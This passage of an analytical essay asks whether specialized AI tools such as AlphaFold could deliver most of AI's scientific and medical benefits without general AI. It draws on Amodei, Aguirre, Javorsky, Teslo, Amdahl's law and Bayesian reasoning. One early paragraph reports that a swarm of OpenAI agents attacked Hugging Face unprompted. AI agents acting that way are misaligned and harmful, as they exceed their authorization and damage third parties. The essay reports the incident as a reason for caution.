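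The claim to investors also goes further than the one in the 2024 essay. A disease becomes a relic only when treatments have reached nearly everyone who needs them. In 2024, Amodei thought some rare cancers might persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He was now addressing potential shareholders, which gave him a reason to choose the most attractive version of his forecast.

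The September statement comes from an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei wants companies to take enough time for safety work to keep up, with outside evaluators checking that they do, but he does not want them to stop training models. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

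If powerful AI comes a year or two later, the 5 to 10 years in his original forecast also start later. How much patients would lose from the delay depends on what specialized tools and weaker general models could achieve in the meantime. The incident also bears on his plan for biology, because he defined powerful AI partly by its many copies being able to work together for long periods without supervision, and OpenAI's agents had used an early form of that ability in the attack.

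## The case that specialized tools are enough

Anthony Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by not building general AI. He is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build AI smarter than humans. He makes the argument in *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Nuclear physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist, he writes, because it already has human ones. He also writes that medicine does not need "a million digital geniuses" in a server farm, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. He thinks it needs powerful instruments for the biologists, chemists and medical researchers it already has.

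Aguirre gives two reasons to think specialized tools would achieve a lot. First, people have barely begun to use the AI they have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Second, some of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI systems, and AlphaFold would fall far below a cap that stopped the largest general models. Webb's remark, however, is about general-purpose language models, so it supports stopping at a certain size but doesn't show that specialized tools could do the same work.

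AlphaFold's users fit Aguirre's picture well. According to Google's account in Fortune, more than a third of them are in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers at the National University of Malaysia use it to study melioidosis, a disease deadlier than dengue, and a group in India uses it to breed soybeans that resist charcoal rot. In both cases the scientists already had the question and the local knowledge, and AlphaFold supplied the protein structure predictions they lacked.

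### A weak and a strong version

"Tools are enough" can mean two things. The weak version is that large benefits are available without general agents. The strong version is that almost all the benefits of general agents are available without them. If *T* is the total benefit people could get from tools, and *G* is the total they could get if they also had general AI, the weak version requires only that *T* is large. The strong version requires that

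*T* / *G* ≈ 1

AlphaFold supports the weak version about as directly as a single example can. It is not a general agent, so if its benefits are as large as its admirers think, large benefits are possible without general agents. It gives very little support to the strong version, because it adds to *T* but provides no information about *G*. To estimate the ratio, someone would have to list what general AI could achieve and work out how much of the list consists of problems like protein structure.

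Aguirre defends the strong version of this case, that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". But he grants that cures for all diseases will take longer without general AI, and he calls this "a real cost".

He does not estimate how much later, but the length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose that tools doubled the speed of biology, while general AI produced Amodei's tenfold increase. A century of progress would take 50 years with tools and 10 with general AI. The strong version can be true over several centuries, because humanity would get the same cures in the end, but false over one lifetime, because most people who are now 60 would not live to use the later ones.

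Aguirre's policy does not depend on the strong version, though. He argues that even the best medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. Someone who takes that danger seriously could accept that a superintelligent system would do things no collection of specialized tools will do, and still prefer the tools because nobody knows how to control such a system. The strong version matters more for persuading people who doubt the danger, since they would give up general AI only if they lost very little by doing so.

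### The argument from waiting

Aguirre also considers that general AI might have some enormous benefit that tools cannot supply. He replies that people could still have it later. If they wait until they can build general AI safely, almost everyone will still share in the benefit, but if they rush and fail, they could lose everything. He therefore does not ask for a permanent ban. He accepts that people may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, provided they first develop the science and institutions to do it safely and humanity as a whole makes the decision.

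A simple calculation shows when waiting is the better choice. Let *B* be the extra benefit of general AI, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *D* the part of the benefit that people lose through delay. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build general AI now, and *q* the chance if they build it later. The expected values are

now: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

later: (1 − *q*)(*B* − *D*) − *qL*

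and waiting is better when

(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > (1 − *q*)*D*

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If the harm from a catastrophe would equal the benefit, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the benefit by less than about a tenth. If the harm would be ten times as large, waiting can still be worthwhile even if it reduces the benefit by more than half.

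Waiting has no advantage if *p* and *q* are equal, because the delay then adds no safety. Aguirre expects the risk to fall partly because AI tools could help people govern more powerful AI. He also hopes for progress in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that people can always shut it down. Programmers can do this today for simple properties of fairly short programs. He calls extending it to AI "a very ambitious program". Waiting also fails if one country or company refuses to wait. Aguirre answers that governments could enforce a limit through the very few companies that supply the specialized chips.

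Better tools strengthen the case for waiting, because whatever they achieve in the meantime reduces *D*. Newport adds in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research centred on very large language models, not AI progress in general. If so, work on systems like AlphaFold could continue during the wait. But some patients whom general AI might have helped cure would still die in that time. Aguirre's phrase "almost everyone" excludes these patients, who would bear most of the harm from his plan.

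### The argument from specialization

Other people prefer specialized AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv argue on technical grounds that general AI is the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long criticized the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

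Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that humans are general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history but loses to software that programmers can easily write.

Their main argument is about limited resources. If a system has a fixed capacity *C* and divides it evenly among *n* unrelated tasks, each task gets

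*C* / *n*

which approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is the best for every problem. In practice, training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each of them if the tasks pull its settings in different directions, an effect known as negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each query to a specialized part of the network. AlphaFold is the paper's main example of what concentration on one task can achieve. An AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry, they argue, would probably fold proteins less well than a specialist.

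This does not show that a general system must be worse at science. The theorem covers every mathematically possible problem, including countless problems with no pattern, while the problems scientists care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Mathematics may be such a case, since Gemini overtook DeepMind's specialized programs at the school Olympiad.

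They reconcile their view with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They agree that future designers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they still expect the system to do better if it works only on proteins.

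Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, and neither shows how much a broad AI would add to science.

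They also want to build something much more ambitious than a set of AlphaFolds. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They say outright that generality is not bad, and they do not ask anyone to hold back. They share Aguirre's admiration for AlphaFold, but a system that met their definition might be what he wants governments to prevent.

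### Objections to autonomy and replacement

Hosseini (2026) objects instead to AI that plans and carries out research on its own. In a newspaper commentary, *Does science need autonomous AI?*, he answers three arguments for it. On health, he says that faster discoveries help only if the AI's aims fit human values, which people disagree about and cannot easily express in code. On cost, he says that the promised savings often leave out human supervision and the repetition of faulty work. On speed, he uses the example of climate change, where he thinks people already have enough evidence and plans, and need policies instead. Emilia Javorsky, a colleague of Aguirre's, makes a similar argument about what limits progress on cancer.

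Climate change is a convenient example for the argument that specialized tools are enough, because so much there depends on policy. Medicine is a harder case, since a government cannot adopt a new antibiotic that nobody has discovered. The concern about the cost of supervision is fair, but it comes without figures, and supervision might be cheap compared with the work it replaces.

He proposes that AI check and strengthen what people produce, which he calls "AI in the loop", instead of the usual arrangement in which people check what an autonomous AI produces. This is a case against autonomy, not against breadth, because an AI that could find errors in papers from many fields would almost certainly be a general-purpose model.

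Some arguments for specialized tools are economic. Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025) accuses the AI industry of "a degree of bait and switch", because companies focus mostly on all-purpose models while some of their most celebrated successes, such as AlphaFold, are domain-specific. It argues that domain-specific models are more likely to give workers new abilities, whereas the pursuit of AGI encourages companies to replace them. Nature's *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), a comment, similarly calls for "pro-worker" AI that amplifies human expertise and expands opportunity. The bait-and-switch accusation is a good answer to anyone who treats AlphaFold as a product of general AI, but it has less force against Hassabis, who already grants that DeepMind's scientific models are specialized.

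The preference for tools now has broad political support. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" people. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg. Support from such a mixed group is evidence that many people want AI to remain a tool, but it isn't evidence that tools would bring nearly all the benefits.

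### Who chooses the tools, and where the data come from

A common reply to Aguirre is that somebody must decide which tools to build, as people did with AlphaFold. The training Aguirre relies on needs a clearly defined goal. Defining that goal is the hard part in many fields, and a general AI might do it for thousands of problems at once.

Supporters of specialized tools can answer that the world has plenty of scientists with good questions. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the focus on AGI makes researchers worse at choosing effective goals. A general-purpose model could also suggest promising problems and leave the decision to a person. So the need to choose research problems is a good argument for tools broader than AlphaFold, but a weaker one for autonomous agents.

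Finding money for specialized tools is harder than finding ideas for them. Prospect concedes that technology companies know how to profit from automation and advertising, but not from tools that complement human workers. Aguirre wants the US government to fund a national programme of AI for science. In May 2026 he extended his proposals in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. The launch announcement, reposted by the blog Donline (2026), lists safety checks that grow stricter with capability and risk, limits on computing power that would block superintelligence, and a plan to make controllable tools more profitable than autonomous agents by tying responsibility to autonomy. These measures would make agents less attractive to investors, but those investors would not necessarily fund protein models instead.

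Another reply is that many problems lack the data a tool would need to learn from. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that large, reliably labelled datasets often do not exist outside carefully prepared tests. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a program hides part of its data and learns to predict the hidden part from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. This helps when scientists have plenty of raw data, such as protein sequences, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. Prospect proposes a market in which companies pay people to produce high-quality data, but most of the data biology lacks would have to come from laboratories.

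A general AI would start with the same gaps. It would have an advantage only if it could plan and run experiments much better than scientists with good tools, as Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to do. AlphaFold's success doesn't show whether that is possible, because the experiments it depended on were already finished.

### How broad a tool can be

Aguirre also counts some very capable general systems as tools. He would allow "oracles", which are clever, general systems that answer questions but do not act, and human-supervised combinations of AI components and ordinary software. He even suggests using half of a fixed amount of computing power for general training and the other half for a narrow range of tasks, to get superhuman skill in one area supported by nearly human understanding.

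He has good reason to want this breadth, since narrow systems can fail in unusual situations. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which need a lot of general knowledge about the world to be reliably safe, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Some scientific tasks are probably similar, and a system as narrow as AlphaFold would not be enough for them.

Whether tools are enough depends on what counts as a tool. AlphaFold is an excellent example of a system trained for one task, but it is hard to believe that such systems could deliver almost everything. The claim is much more plausible if tools include an oracle that knows every scientific field, but then the evidence for it has to come from general-purpose models rather than from AlphaFold.

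Broader tools are also harder to control. Aguirre requires people to make the important decisions, and he wants any autonomous part of a system to come with a numerical estimate of its chance of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. AlphaFold easily meets the first condition. Aguirre is less confident about general tools, saying only that "maybe" people can manage powerful ones, and he limits that answer to systems about as capable as the best ones of early 2025.

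In a footnote he admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A short program can ask an oracle what to do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. He suggests training such systems with little ability to plan, or designing them to avoid answering questions about what to do. But one of the most useful things a scientist could ask an oracle is which experiment to do next.

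## The view that intelligence is not what holds science back

Good advice about which experiment to do next is less useful if the experiment takes ten years or nobody will fund it. Some people think most of medicine has these problems. They doubt both that AlphaFold foreshadows what general AI will do and that tools like AlphaFold can deliver large benefits by themselves.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, makes this case about cancer. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) proposes asking of any complex problem whether a lack of intelligence is what blocks a solution. If it isn't, people should find out what is. If it is, they should ask whether current AI can already solve the problem.

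Protein structure passes her test because it was a single well-defined problem. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she adds that AlphaFold's success owed as much to data as to AI, because it depended on the Protein Data Bank. She thinks cancer mostly fails the test, for three main reasons.

- **Data.** Biology has no complete set of rules from which an AI could reason, so it has to learn from measurements, and many of these are poor. Javorsky says that American hospitals keep their electronic records mainly for billing, that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and that 97% of cures in mice fail in humans.
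- **Time.** Most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years to show whether a treatment works.
- **Incentives.** Researchers used AI to discover halicin, an antibiotic, and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Javorsky blames the market, because doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to avoid resistance, which leaves little to sell.

Javorsky's historical evidence is weaker than these examples. She argues that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed flat. The Center for Humane Technology later pointed out that the paper behind the 73-day figure gives no method for it. She also describes cancer mortality as largely flat, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% annual fall in death rates that Amodei cites. Over 20 years, a fall of that size would cut the death rate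 by about a third.

Flat drug approvals could also mean that the remaining problems are harder. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites a finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If drug development is similar, medicine may need much more intelligence just to keep its present pace. Mukunda himself concludes that intelligence will bring smaller and smaller gains, because people apply it first where feedback is fast and clear.

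### A plan that uses existing AI

Javorsky's alternative, set out in AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward*, has three parts. The first is to fund AI tools that already exist, such as programs that predict a compound's toxicity or look for new uses for approved drugs. The second is to back promising work in oncology, including wider screening, a national store of cancer data, and trials that test several drugs at once. The third is to remove ten obstacles to medical progress, including a lack of long-term data on healthy people, unpublished failed experiments, and payment systems that reward treating a disease more than curing it.

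Javorsky calls the lack of good surrogate biomarkers the most valuable technical problem in medicine. Surrogate biomarkers are early signs, in the blood for example, that reliably predict how a patient will fare. With them, a trial could finish before the disease had run its course. Finding them in large datasets is partly a problem of intelligence, so her top priority counts somewhat against her thesis. But she expects validating them to take at least one full cycle of the disease, and no AI can shorten that first wait.

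Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, agrees with her about incentives and the difficulty of biology. But in *F Cancer* he says she underrates how much the right algorithm matters and how far away it is. He thinks beating cancer will take both reform and deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. In the near term, he expects more from better tools for human researchers than from radical discoveries by AI. He therefore shares Hassabis's belief that better machine intelligence is necessary, but not his confidence that present methods will soon provide it.

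### Slow diffusion

A discovery also has to spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models does not bring an equally sudden improvement in people's lives. They present this as a worldview and their median expectation, not as a proof.

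Medicine may be a partial exception. Amodei notes that drugs are slow to develop but, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight, are generally used once they exist. AlphaFold also reached millions of researchers within a few years. But those researchers could use its predictions without the factory, prescription and regulatory approval that a new treatment needs.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

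Suppose AI can speed up a share *p* of the time that a research project takes. It makes that part *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces to a four-page 1967 paper about parallel processors. If *p* is 0.5, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed, because half of the original time remains. A tenfold gain, which Amodei forecasts for biology, requires *p* to be at least 0.9. The AI would have to be infinitely fast if *p* were exactly 0.9, and 19 times faster if *p* were 0.95. These values of *p* are illustrative, not measured.

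Under the formula, a tool that helps with only a small part of the work can save little time overall. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

Amdahl's law treats the other steps as fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model that allows for this. Progress in the model depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how rigid the bottlenecks are. With the most rigid bottlenecks, unlimited skill at half of the tasks doubles the rate of progress, as in Amdahl's law. With less rigid bottlenecks (parameter θ at −1), Jones's equation gives a fourfold gain over research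 done entirely by people, because plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another.

Jones also finds that a small improvement in machine intelligence speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. That return shrinks as the machines improve, since more of the budget then goes to tasks only people can do. More spending can add scientists to those tasks, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up, so medical trials are probably closer to the rigid case.

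### Drug trials

Suppose discovery and laboratory work on a drug take 5 years, and trials and approval take another 7.5 years, the middle of the range Amodei gives.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Discovery takes no time | 7.5 years | 1.7 |
| Discovery ten times faster, and trials and approval take one year | 1.5 years | 8.3 |

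Nearly all of the possible gain comes from the last line. Amodei has defended something similar, telling Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed, and better design could raise that figure. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results.

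Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, uses osteoporosis as her test case. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of final, large-scale trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development, though by Amodei's reasoning companies should be eager to develop such drugs. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent, so a final trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

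The developers answer that much better drugs would need much smaller trials. In a simple trial, the number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. The osteoporosis figures are consistent with this, because they show that drugs in that field usually work, not that they work dramatically well. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but does not consider this a general solution. It clearly isn't one for slow diseases, since even an excellent drug against ageing might take decades to prove effective.

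Javorsky does not think Amodei's example of the COVID vaccines applies to cancer. The vaccines could be approved quickly because people exposed to the virus showed symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so researchers could soon see whether a vaccine worked. Scientists had also been developing mRNA technology for over a decade already.

Better trial design is a more promising answer. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that AI could predict toxicity without tests on several animal species, choose doses more accurately, and develop surrogate endpoints, the early measurements that Javorsky also wants. It could also build synthetic control arms, in which a model of untreated patients replaces some of the people a trial would otherwise recruit. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, would let regulators accept some AI evidence, but only from models that developers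 have tested against real patients' outcomes. It says regulators should still require a randomized human trial where nothing else can settle the uncertainty.

Even a good endpoint can take a long time to win acceptance. Researchers needed 12 years to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames weak funding, an opaque approval process and data scattered among companies, not a lack of scientific ability. She also thinks the AI that is supposed to shorten trials needs far more data from early human trials before its predictions can become nearly certain.

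General agents might also help with these institutional steps, where they have an advantage over a protein model. They could draft regulatory submissions, match patients to trials, or find cheaper ways to manufacture treatments. Javorsky herself hopes AI will lower the price of CAR-T therapy, now more than $400,000, and take over much of health care's administration. But she warns that AI will amplify bad incentives if nobody changes them. For example, AI note-taking programs were supposed to give doctors more time for patients, but they have also inflated bills. Teslo expects automated paperwork to help only a little without deeper regulatory reform.

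### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law applies to how long one project takes, not how many projects succeed. If AI raised the success rate of drugs entering trials from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though no single drug would arrive sooner. The largest possible increase is tenfold, at a success rate of 100%.

Parallel work is also missing. Ten teams can test ten drugs in the time one team takes to test one, and Amodei's forecast relies heavily on this. It works well when the trials don't depend on one another's results, but poorly when researchers need the results of each trial to decide what to try next. If the pipeline takes 7 to 8 years, they can complete only one full round of such learning in a decade. Patients are also scarce, and testing ten osteoporosis drugs at once would require 100,000 to 160,000 volunteers and $5 billion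 to $10 billion.

More seriously, the formula assumes the project will eventually finish. Nobody knows how long human scientists would need to find a cure for Alzheimer's, so the search could take up almost all of the time, and *p* could be close to 1. Mukunda's own example, the Manhattan Project, illustrates the problem. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, took only 4% of the budget, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The small share shows that cleverness was not enough, but there would have been no bomb without the physicists.

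### The consequences for AlphaFold

If slow trials and bad incentives limit what general AI can do for patients, they also limit what AlphaFold can do. For example, if a drug project would have spent one of its 12.5 years measuring a protein's structure, an instant prediction would make the project about 9% faster. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) adds that even perfect structures for every protein would leave scientists little closer to explaining why cancers spread, and that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market. Javorsky's roadmap also predicts that today's AI tools will fall short of their potential unless the obstacles around them are removed.

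The bottleneck view therefore supports Aguirre's side, though awkwardly. If *p* is 0.5, specialized tools that work ten times faster than people would speed up research by a factor of 1.8, and infinitely fast general AI would speed it up by a factor of only 2. Tools would then provide about nine-tenths of the speed that general AI could, but mainly because neither would speed up research very much.

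That comparison assumes that both kinds of AI can help with only the same half of the work. If general agents could also do trial design, manufacturing and administration, they might raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, and the maximum gain would rise from twofold to tenfold. AlphaFold shows that AI can make *s* enormous for one task, but it doesn't show how large *p* could become.

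## What one success can and cannot show

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. People who think specialized tools are enough would have expected a system like AlphaFold to succeed on a problem like protein structure, and so would most people who think the harder problems need general AI. Its success is therefore only weak evidence for either view over the other.

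### The probability of success under each view

An example with invented numbers shows how little. Let *T* be the hypothesis that specialized tools capture most of the benefits AI can bring to science, and *G* the hypothesis that most of the remaining benefits need general AI. Assume for simplicity that exactly one of them is true, and that a reader starts by giving each a probability of 50%. If *S* stands for AlphaFold's success, Bayes' theorem gives the reader's new confidence in *T*:

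P(*T* | *S*) = P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*)]

Suppose AlphaFold had a 0.9 chance of succeeding if *T* is true and a 0.8 chance if *G* is true. Then

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

and the reader's confidence in *T* rises from 50% to only about 53%. The 0.8 is high because *G* allows specialized tools to do well on some problems. Hassabis believes something close to *G*, and he started AlphaFold.

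Now suppose that a specialized system succeeded on a problem with little data and no clear score. Someone who believes *T* might have given this a probability of 0.5, but someone who believes *G* should have thought it unlikely, say 0.1. The same formula now gives

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is 1.125 for AlphaFold and 5 for the harder problem, so it would take 14 independent successes like AlphaFold to change the reader's estimate as much as one success on the harder problem. DeepMind's successes aren't independent, since one company picked the problems by the same criteria.

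How surprising AlphaFold was also makes no difference. Most people expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for it, so perhaps the true probabilities were 0.09 and 0.08, but the reader would still end up at 53%.

The critics' best reply is to dispute the 0.8. Anyone who believed in 2015 that protein structure itself would need general AI should have changed their mind a lot. If they had given a specialized system a 0.3 chance of success, the formula would give 75%. But that refutes a stronger claim than the one Hassabis makes now.

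### Problems chosen to suit the method

In Hassabis and Manyika's 2026 conversation, Hassabis named three things that DeepMind looks for in a problem before it applies current AI techniques:

- a huge space of possible solutions, too large to search by brute force;
- enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can generate more, and ideally both;
- a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a natural system.

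Protein structure had all three. Kohli (2026), who leads DeepMind's science programme, says in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that it had "all the right ingredients" for AI. The plasma controller relied on a simulator for its data and on a scoring formula for its objective. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain in the Google DeepMind essay *A new golden age of discovery* that both the simulator and a suitable learning algorithm had only just become available.

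The essay adds that many problems suit AI in principle but lack the necessary inputs, and that DeepMind sets these aside for later. AlphaFold and the plasma controller addressed problems that already had those inputs, so they are a poor guide to how well AI will do on the problems that remain.

Suppose a share *f* of important problems have Hassabis's three features, and that specialized tools can solve a fraction *a* of those problems and a fraction *b* of the others. Overall they can solve

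*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

AlphaFold and the plasma controller are evidence that narrow tools can solve a large share of the problems that resemble theirs. The two camps disagree about what share of important problems are of this kind, and about how many of the rest narrow tools can solve. If tools can solve 90% of the problems of this kind and 10% of the rest, they can solve 18% of important problems when a tenth are of this kind, and 66% when seven tenths are.

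DeepMind picked hard problems, though. Kohli says he wants only problems that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve within a decade. AlphaFold and the plasma controller therefore show that AI can solve some problems that are very hard for people, provided the problems have the right form.

People can also give a problem the right form. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis set up the protein-prediction contest in 1994, which gave the field an agreed score. Journals required researchers to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank before publishing them, and professional curators kept the data to a common standard. Without these decisions, protein structure might have been one of the problems DeepMind put aside. The share *f* can therefore grow if either people or general AI do this work in other fields.

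### How many problems are like this?

Hassabis told Manyika that "a lot of problems fit that description", and gave fusion, weather, materials and mathematics as examples. Jennifer Listgarten, who works on AI and biology at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks very few do. In *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*, Listgarten (2023) calls protein structure arguably the only problem in biology, and possibly in all the sciences, that DeepMind could have tackled successfully at the time. Her reasons are nearly the same as Hassabis's: the problem was easy to define in numbers, researchers already had enough data, and they could test a program on known structures it had not seen. She adds that scientists may not yet have formulated the most interesting questions.

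The data were also expensive. Listgarten cites a conservative estimate of $20 billion to replace the Protein Data Bank, at about $100,000 a structure. Predicting the shapes of RNA molecules is a very similar problem, but in 2022 scientists had only 1,663 RNA structures, about a hundredth of the number of protein structures AlphaFold learned from.

Listgarten compares having AI generate the missing data to building a perpetual motion machine, because a model that trains on its own output learns nothing new unless information enters from outside. Simulated data worked for the plasma controller because the simulator contained physical equations that the network had not yet learned. AlphaFold trained on some of its own predictions, but it made them from real protein sequences. A field that lacks both data and equations has no such source of outside information.

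Neither Hassabis nor Listgarten supports their estimate with a count. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (Gao and Wang, 2023) comes closest. It analysed the text of 74.6 million publications and 7.1 million patents, and found considerable potential for AI to benefit many scientific fields. That weakly supports Hassabis's estimate, but a field can benefit from AI in many small ways without containing another problem like protein structure.

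There is better evidence about where scientists have already used AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences used AI. It found 310,957, or 0.75%. They then mapped the papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, and measured how widely random batches were spread. Batches of papers that used AI were typically spread 4.63% less widely than batches of papers that did not. Plentiful data in some areas seemed to be a major reason for this concentration, whereas a topic's funding priority and original impact were almost unrelated to it.

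These results fit the idea that AI succeeds where data are plentiful. They do not show that it would fail elsewhere, because researchers may choose data-rich topics simply to publish faster. The 0.75% is also an average over decades, most of them before AlphaFold, so it does not limit *f*. Hao and colleagues' early results for generative AI, including language models, show a similar pattern. If that holds up, broader models have not yet led scientists into data-poor areas.

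Even problems close to predicting protein structure can be quite different from it. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* counts at least four separate folding problems, of which AlphaFold solved one. The others are how the folding happens, what proteins that never fold are for, and why some proteins misfold, which matters for diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Progress on structure prediction itself may have slowed too. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral argues that gains since AlphaFold 2 have been marginal, although Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded, has raised $600 million and then another $2 billion. The Protein Data Bank has grown only from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to about 240,000. Calling the gains marginal is one blogger's judgement, and AlphaFold 3 did extend the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules.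 But if far more investment brought only modest gains on the same kind of problem, one success is weak evidence that AI will do equally well on a different kind.

### Total benefit and extra benefit

Even a good estimate of what specialized tools can do would not settle how much general AI would add. Imagine 100 important problems of equal value and two possible worlds:

| | Solved by specialized tools | Solved only with general AI | Solved by neither |
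|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| World B | 85 | 5 | 10 |

AlphaFold exists in both worlds, as one of the 40 or one of the 85. The weak version of the critics' claim, that large benefits are available without general agents, is true in both. In World A, the developers' claim that many of the harder problems need general AI is also true, so AlphaFold's success cannot refute either claim.

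The critics' stronger claim, that tools deliver almost everything, is false in World A but roughly true in World B, where tools solve 85 of the 90 problems that any AI can solve.

AlphaFold's success slightly weakens the case for building general AI, although developers sometimes count it among the benefits to expect from general AI. Every problem that a specialized tool solves is one that general AI no longer needs to solve. If AlphaFold had failed, predicting protein structures would remain a possible reason to build general AI. However, general AI might use AlphaFold to solve problems that neither could solve alone, which would make general AI more valuable and could outweigh this effect.

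Griffin and colleagues recommend similar accounting for AI in science. They write that an assessment of an AI model should make clear the "additionality" of AI, meaning how much the result depends on it. They expect AI to bring the greatest marginal benefit where it has an advantage over people and relieves a real bottleneck, not where it automates what scientists already do well. Both points apply equally to general AI, where the comparison should be with scientists who already have good tools.

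### From narrow success to general promise

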